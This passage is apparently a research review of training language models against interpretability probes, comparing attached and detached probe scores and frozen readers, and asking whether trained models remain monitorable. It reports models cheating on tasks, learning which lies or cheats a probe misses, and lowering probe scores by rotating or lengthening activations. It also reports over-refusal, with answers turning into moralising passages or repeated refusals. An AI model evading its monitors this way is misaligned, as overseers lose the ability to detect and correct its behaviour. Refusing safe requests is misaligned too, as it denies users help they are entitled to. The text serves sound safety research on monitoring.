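The detached rewards reduced harmfulness much further, but they also made the models refuse more safe requests. The way the researchers chose checkpoints understates this increase in refusals. They took the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of general performance and answered at least 80% of a set of safe requests. Mistral with the frozen reader answered exactly 80% of that set but only 67% of the unseen requests. The drop is partly because the unseen requests were harder. The starting model answered 91% of them, compared with 98% of the set used to choose checkpoints.

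More refusals don't fully explain the lower harmfulness. The attached method never scored below 0.15 at any strength that met the same two conditions, while the detached reward did at many of its settings. Fel and colleagues tried more variations of the detached reward, including six discount factors and four numbers of samples per prompt, which gave it more chances to produce a good checkpoint. But luck is unlikely to explain low scores at so many settings.

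It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from detaching the score, because the two methods also differed in how they fitted the probe and assigned penalties to tokens, and each setting had only one random seed. Libon and colleagues also reported a better result for their own method on Mistral, 0.06 instead of 0.21 on requests from the same dataset, though with different checkpoints and perhaps a different judge model.

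Freezing the reader made little difference to harmfulness, which was between 0.01 and 0.03 in all four detached runs. Even with a frozen reader, the answers stopped being useful after longer training and turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, both of which the reader scored as harmless.

Longer training with the attached loss increased the length of the activations, which can lower a linear score without changing the text. The training code ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual length. Some tokens eventually passed that limit and stopped contributing to the loss, so the loss could be low even if the answers were still harmful. With the frozen reader, the length of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of its starting value.

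### Why similar set-ups gave different results

The table compares these experiments with two earlier ones: the Countdown task, where Fel and colleagues penalised a model for opening a forbidden file, and Wong and colleagues' programming task. The Countdown probe was linear, and the programming probe was attention-based.

| Experiment | Probe weights | Reader | Score | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
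| Harmlessness, hinge loss | fixed | current policy | attached | small |
| Harmlessness, hinge loss | updated | current policy | attached | large |
| Harmlessness, reward | updated | current policy | detached | large |
| Harmlessness, reward | fixed | frozen copy | detached | large |
| Countdown | fixed | current policy | attached or detached | cheating almost stopped |
| Programming | fixed | current policy | detached | most runs still ended in cheating |

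On Countdown, a fixed probe with an attached score changed behaviour, even though the same combination failed with the hinge loss. This is probably partly because the Countdown update included the sampling term, which directly made high-scoring attempts less likely. Shifting all the scores in a group equally also earned no extra reward, because scores were compared within groups, and the task had an easy honest solution.

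The programming result shows that blocking gradients through the probe isn't enough when the probe scores some answers wrongly from the start. Reading activations from a frozen model would have kept the later drift out of the reward, but the probe would still have scored the same programs wrongly. Cundy and Gleave's policy likewise learned which lies a probe on the original model would miss.

### Is a detached score only a slower version of an attached one?

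Some critics argue that detaching the score only delays the same failure. The policy's weights also produce its activations, so any update can change both, and the policy gets more reward if the update happens to lower the probe's score. Reinforcement learning is designed for objectives that have no usable gradient, so it should still be able to reach the same solution without a gradient through the probe. These critics add that slower training might even make things worse, because the policy has more time to explore before the penalty removes the misbehaviour.

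Defenders reply that a detached score puts no direct pressure on the activations behind a fixed text. The gradient shows why. After a small change Δθ in the weights, the score of an answer y changes by about ∇s(y)·Δθ. An attached penalty on y adds −η∇s(y) to Δθ through the activation term, where η is the step size. This changes the score by

−η‖∇s(y)‖²,

which is never positive. A detached penalty on a sampled answer y′ changes the score of y by

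−η s(y′) ∇s(y)·∇ log π(y′),

which may be positive, negative or zero.

In an extreme case, one could in principle rotate all of a network's activations and adjust its weights so that every answer keeps the same probability. A fixed probe might then give cheating answers lower scores, which would raise the policy's reward. But because the probabilities don't change, ∇ log π is zero in that direction for every answer, and the sampling term never pushes the weights that way, however much the reward would rise. An attached score would push them that way, because its gradient passes through the probe to the activations.

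The activations can still change, although the defenders are right that there is no direct pressure. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, scores on the same texts drifted downwards under a detached penalty, possibly because the features the probe detects also help determine what the policy writes. Suppose that in the example with a and c, a single parameter controlled both. Making cheating less likely would then also lower the probe's score for any cheating text. If the policy later learned to cheat again through other weights, the probe might miss it.

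The critics have a stronger case about rare answers that a probe misjudges. Suppose one answer in 10,000 cheats and escapes the probe. Each Countdown run sampled 76,800 attempts, enough to include about eight such answers. Prasad and colleagues scored about 11.8 million interventions, enough to include more than a thousand. If these answers receive higher rewards than honest ones, training will reinforce them through the sampling term, which is present both when the score is detached and when the reader is frozen.

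The existing experiments are too short to settle how long a detached score remains useful. The main harmlessness comparison lasted about 50 updates, and the Countdown runs lasted 150. In longer harmlessness runs, the answers deteriorated even with a frozen reader.

### Comparing a frozen and a changing reader directly

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) more directly compares activations from a frozen copy of the starting policy with activations from the policy as it changes. Chu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO, adding 0.3 times a scorer's output to the score of an ordinary reward model. The scorer takes activations for the prompt and the answer. It is a neural network with fewer than a million parameters, rather than a linear probe, and its weights were kept fixed while the policy trained.

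The trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the frozen copy and 87.1% with the changing reader. GRPO without the extra score reached 84.3%. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the scorer's output was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing reader.

Chu attributes the difference to representation drift, but the variances don't isolate that effect. With a frozen reader, the variance on a fixed set of texts would be zero, so a variance of 0.002 suggests that the texts changed too. The 0.087 may therefore combine changes in the text with changes in the activations. The win rates are more relevant because they measure the answers independently of the scorer. But a language model judged the answers, and the win rates don't show whether the policy had exploited the scorer.

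The result still favours reading activations from a frozen model when developers don't plan to update the probe. This can also require little extra computation, because training with a KL penalty already runs a copy of the starting model on the policy's answers, and those runs can supply the activations.

The main disadvantage of a frozen copy is that it contains only the information the starting model had. A copy made before Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned their models to hide something would not contain the secret, so a probe reading that copy might be unable to detect that a denial is a lie. The current policy does contain the secret, but a probe that reads the policy's activations may need updating.

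## Can the behaviour still be read from the model after training?

A low probe score is weak evidence of good behaviour if training pushed the score down, so a developer who used a probe as a reward needs another check. Whether the model's activations can still provide one is a separate question from whether the behaviour improved. On Countdown, the arithmetic task with a forbidden answer file, training with an attached score stopped the cheating but left the original probe almost useless. In the harmlessness experiments of Libon and colleagues, models trained against a fixed probe still gave harmful answers, but a newly fitted linear probe separated harmful from harmless text as well as before training.

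### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a model is still monitorable depends on how much of the monitor one is willing to replace. Fel and colleagues define five levels, each of which allows one more part of the original linear probe to change:

| Level | Direction | Kind of probe | Layer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original probe | same | same | same | same |
| 2. Refitted linear probe | may change | same | same | same |
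| 3. Refitted non-linear probe | may change | may change | same | same |
| 4. Probe on another layer | may change | may change | may change | same |
| 5. Separate model | may change | may change | may change | may change |

If the original probe fails but a refitted linear probe works, the layer still contains the information in linear form. If only a non-linear probe works, the layer still contains the information, but no weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover it. A separate model that reads the prompt or the answer may be a good monitor, but it provides no evidence about the trained model's activations.

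Success at a higher level is also weaker evidence about what the model itself represents. A flexible probe may compute that an answer is harmful from the words in the text, which the activations also encode, instead of detecting a signal for harm that the model already has.

### Original and refitted probes

To measure what probes could still detect, Fel and colleagues ran labelled text through the trained models and compared the original linear probe with a refitted one, both at layer 19. They used the starting model's attempts for Countdown and 1,000 answers from BeaverTails for harmlessness. They had not used any of this text to fit the original probes.

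| | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after attached score | Original probe, after detached score or frozen reader | Refitted probe, after attached score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmlessness, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The attached score caused most of the drop in probe accuracy, but the Countdown probe also got worse without it. A balanced accuracy of 0.98 means an average error rate of 2%, while 0.87 to 0.90 means a rate of 10% to 13%, which is at least five times as high.

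A uniform shift in the scores, like the one that made Libon and colleagues' fixed probe fail, could explain part of the fall in balanced accuracy on Countdown. It could not explain the fall in AUROC on harmlessness, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. In Fel and colleagues' runs, the ranking deteriorated within 50 updates, whether training used a fixed or a refitted probe.

Longer training made the ranking even worse. After 400 updates on Mistral with an attached score, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its sign would have given 0.70, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that it should be reversed. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. A small neural network scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and its advantage was similar in a model trained without a penalty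 for harm.

Keeping a spare probe on another layer would not have helped much. Training used only the probe on layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers.

A further experiment supports the view that the gradient through the probe was the cause. Fel and colleagues started with a loss that scored answers on a frozen copy, so it could affect the policy only through its token probabilities. Adding the attached loss lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. DPO and another method based only on judgements of the text left it at 0.86 to 0.87. Each of these harmlessness results comes from a single random seed.

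Libon and colleagues refitted linear probes on their own trained models and report the AUROC at the best layer:

| | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training on updated linear probes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training on 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Refitted probes did about as well on the models trained against fixed probes, most of which remained harmful, so a successful refit is weak evidence that behaviour improved. The dishonesty figures are for lies the models were instructed to tell. On MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty, the refitted probe was a poor monitor of lying even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73. Afterwards its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72, a drop within the margin of error with 100 examples in each group.

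### Longer activations

Training through a probe can also lower its score by making activations longer. Suppose w·h is −1 for a harmful answer and −3 for a safe one, and b is 2. The scores are 1 and −1, so a threshold of zero separates the answers. If training triples the length of both activations without changing their direction, the scores become −1 and −7, and the probe classifies both answers as safe. The harmful answer still scores higher than the safe one, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

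Many networks rescale activations before each layer uses them, so growth in their length may have little effect on the answers. Libon and colleagues divide activations by a typical length before scoring them, but they estimate that length once, on the starting model, so the division doesn't correct for later growth.

Fel and colleagues saw activations grow longer with an attached score, until some tokens' activations passed the length limit beyond which the training code ignored those tokens. In the longest attached runs, they tracked only activations below that limit, so their measurements probably understate the growth. With a frozen reader, longer activations in the policy can't change the score, so the score doesn't reward lengthening them.

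### Three changes in how a network represents a concept

Fel and colleagues found three ways a probe's original direction can stop working. The clearest examples come from an image model they trained to classify birds without relying on the background. In those experiments they penalised or deleted a direction in the activations, which is closer to using an attached score than a detached reward.

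The concept can move to another direction. When the researchers penalised one fixed direction for the background, the classifier relied less on that direction, but the difference of means between land and water backgrounds moved away from it. Recalculating the direction every 100 updates let the penalty follow this shift. A refitted linear probe can detect a concept that has moved.

The concept can also disappear from the layer. Some of the penalties fall when the background's component in the activation shrinks. Under one of them, birds on land and birds on water ended up with nearly the same activations, and even a refitted non-linear probe could not tell them apart. Losing a concept is not always desirable for a language model, which has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

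Finally, the concept can persist in a non-linear form. Suppose c and x are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, where x is the concept and c is an unrelated feature. If an activation contains c and the product cx, the four cases are:

| | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| x = −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of x, and any linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But multiplying the two entries gives c²x = x, so a non-linear probe can recover the concept perfectly.

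Something similar happened when the researchers applied LEACE, a method that removes linearly readable information, at layer 9 of the image model. At that layer, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, while non-linear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers, so the network had kept the information and converted it back into a linearly readable form.

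Updating a probe often can encourage this third change. Fel and colleagues trained a small artificial network while repeatedly finding and deleting the direction of an unwanted feature. With at least 20 training updates between deletions, the feature returned in a linear form, and a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of its variance. With at most 10 updates, a linear probe explained less than 2%, but a non-linear one explained 99%. The network still used the feature, since its accuracy after a fresh deletion was 0.80 and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 0.652.

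This could be a problem for methods that update the probe after every step, as Libon and colleagues do. It did not show up in the harmlessness experiments, where a non-linear probe added very little. But those experiments used a penalty, which is weaker than deletion, and ran for far fewer updates than the artificial network did.

### Why a deleted concept comes back

Fel and colleagues explain the movement to a new direction using a simpler network with two linear layers. Its inputs are several useful features and one unwanted feature, x, which also helps predict the target. The first layer turns the inputs into hidden activations, and the second predicts the target from a weighted sum of them. After ordinary training, they delete the directions that encode x and continue training with the deletion in place.

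Let c now be the vector by which x enters the hidden activations, and let u be the part of the output weights that the deletion leaves intact. If δ is the prediction minus the target, and E denotes the average over examples, then c changes at the rate

dc/dt = −u E[δx].

Before the deletion, the network predicts as well as it can, so its errors are uncorrelated with x and E[δx] is zero. After the deletion, the predictions lack x's contribution, so the errors become correlated with x. Training then adds x back along u, the direction from which the output already gets the useful features. The old encoding of x receives no gradient, so it stays where it was.

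Suppose x has variance 1 and a weight of 2 in the best prediction, and u has length 1. With squared error, E[δx] is −2 just after the deletion. One update with a step size of 0.1 changes c by 0.2u, so x regains a weight of 0.2 in the output, a tenth of its former weight. The rate doesn't depend on how much of x remained after the deletion, so even a perfect deletion doesn't delay the return.

The derivation assumes that x starts with its own hidden direction. Fel and colleagues impose this direction because such a network would not necessarily develop one. The numbers above hold only if x is also independent of the useful features. If x is strongly correlated with them, they can partly replace it. About half of the reliance on x then returns quickly and the rest more slowly, so stopping early can keep some of the benefit.

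The most important assumption is that the task still rewards using x. This is much less true of Countdown, where an honest strategy could earn the full reward. The calculation also describes complete deletion, which corresponds to an extremely strong penalty on the activations. A detached score from a frozen probe does not restrict the policy's activations in this way, so this mechanism alone cannot explain why a probe deteriorates under that kind of training.

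### Why a rotated direction need not disable the probe

A concept's direction can rotate far while the original probe keeps working. In the harmlessness runs, attached scores rotated the difference of means by up to 62° on Mistral and 58° on Llama. With a frozen reader, the direction also rotated by about 50° on Mistral, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The changes were largest around layer 19 and above, and small below layer 12.

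Suppose the mean activations of two groups differ by (3, 0), and within each group the two entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.98. If training changes the difference to (3, 3.6), the second entry also indicates the concept, and the difference of means rotates by 50°. The probe's AUROC is still 0.98 because the gap along its direction is still 3.

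If the difference becomes (0.5, 3) instead, the original probe's AUROC falls to 0.64, while a refitted probe still reaches 0.98. The original probe's AUROC therefore depends on the gap along its direction, relative to the spread of activations along that direction. Optimising against an attached score can reduce that gap directly.

The refitted Countdown probes are consistent with this explanation. After training with an attached score, their average cosine with the original direction was 0.53, an angle of 58°. In the other versions, the cosine was 0.65 to 0.75, or 41° to 49°, and the original probe remained far more accurate than it did with the attached score. Measuring only the angle would have made the difference between the methods look much smaller. Some of the rotation may be due to chance, because different directions can separate the same examples about equally well.

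### What refitting requires

Refitting a probe requires trustworthy labels for the trained model's current behaviour. The main tests instead had the trained model reprocess old examples, which were the starting model's attempts for Countdown and existing BeaverTails answers for harmlessness. Libon and colleagues also tested their probes on answers to the fine-tuning prompts, but the starting model had written those too.

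Re-encoding previously labelled text with the trained network shows whether the network still distinguishes the labelled classes. This takes little effort, and a failure would be an important warning. Success is less informative because the wording alone may be enough to tell the examples apart. When Fel and colleagues trained a model to be less sycophantic, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe separated the test replies perfectly. But all the replies came from a few templates, such as "I stand corrected" for giving in and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response" for holding firm, so a probe could separate them by recognising the phrases.

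The Countdown test is somewhat harder because the probe's examples come from the token that opens an action, before the file name appears. However, the model may already have written what it is about to do.

Old examples of a behaviour can't show whether a probe detects new forms of it. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the policy moved towards kinds of cheating that the probe already misclassified, so refitting the probe on the old kinds would not necessarily have helped. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors had a similar weakness, even when fitted on the same model's activations.

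A refitted probe can respond to a topic rather than to behaviour. In an example from Libon and colleagues, the trained Llama answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe. The refitted probe classified the recipe as harmless overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that harmfulness remains detectable, but for someone monitoring what the model does, those high scores are false alarms.

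The labels are hardest to get when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a judge catches every deceptive answer but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge flags 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only 9% of the flagged answers are deceptive. A probe fitted on those labels would mostly learn the judge's mistakes.

A log of opened files avoids this problem on Countdown, but there is no such record when the model lies about information that only it has. A developer who can reliably label the trained model's answers can also measure its behaviour directly, so the refitted probe is useful mainly for checking answers that nobody has time to label.

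### Should developers use interpretability tools in training?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued against such training in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) because a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better. Developers would then be unable to rely on those tools to detect the bad behaviour.

Libon and colleagues agree that their fixed probes illustrate the danger, but they argue that a complete ban goes too far because updated probes improved behaviour and new linear probes still worked afterwards. Fel and colleagues argue that the changes they found are predictable and that a suitable monitor can detect each one. They add that ordinary training may already make models harder to monitor, for instance when developers adjust rewards after noticing misbehaviour.

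These replies are convincing for behaviours that developers can already label. They are weaker for unknown behaviours, because nobody knows what to refit the probe on and an unchanged tool might provide the only warning. A refitted probe also can't detect a concept that has vanished from the layer it reads. Fel and colleagues accept that their list of changes may be incomplete, since a network could spread a concept over several layers or tokens, and that what happens in frontier-scale models is still an open question.

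In *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (2026), Tom McGrath of Goodfire argues for deliberately using a model's internal representations in training. Fel and colleagues develop the idea in a paper with McGrath as one of its two senior authors. A reward for passing tests can't distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that cheated, but a developer could use internal representations to specify which concepts the model should rely on or express. Their sycophancy experiment supports this, because filtering the training data had barely helped there. But Goodfire has been criticised for investing in this work, and attached scores damaged the original probes, which is a good reason for caution.

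Some supporters of training on these tools also argue that a sophisticated deceptive model might defeat a probe but an unsophisticated one could not, so using the probe early could prevent the sophisticated one from developing. The experiments with small models count against this. Yeung and Ramaswamy's tiny policy exploited its probe without being a sophisticated deceiver.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, takes a position between the two. He doesn't know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to do the research to find out. He calls this a normal area of safety research that he and several other groups have worked on. Libon and colleagues agree that both the benefits and the risks need more empirical study.

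Nanda sees little immediate risk or benefit, because frontier developers' training systems would be very difficult to adapt. A commenter on Nanda's post asks whether developers could simply use internals in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. This probably depends on the method. A detached score from a frozen copy should be easier to add than an attached one, because training with a KL penalty already runs such a copy. The detached score also did less damage to the original probe.
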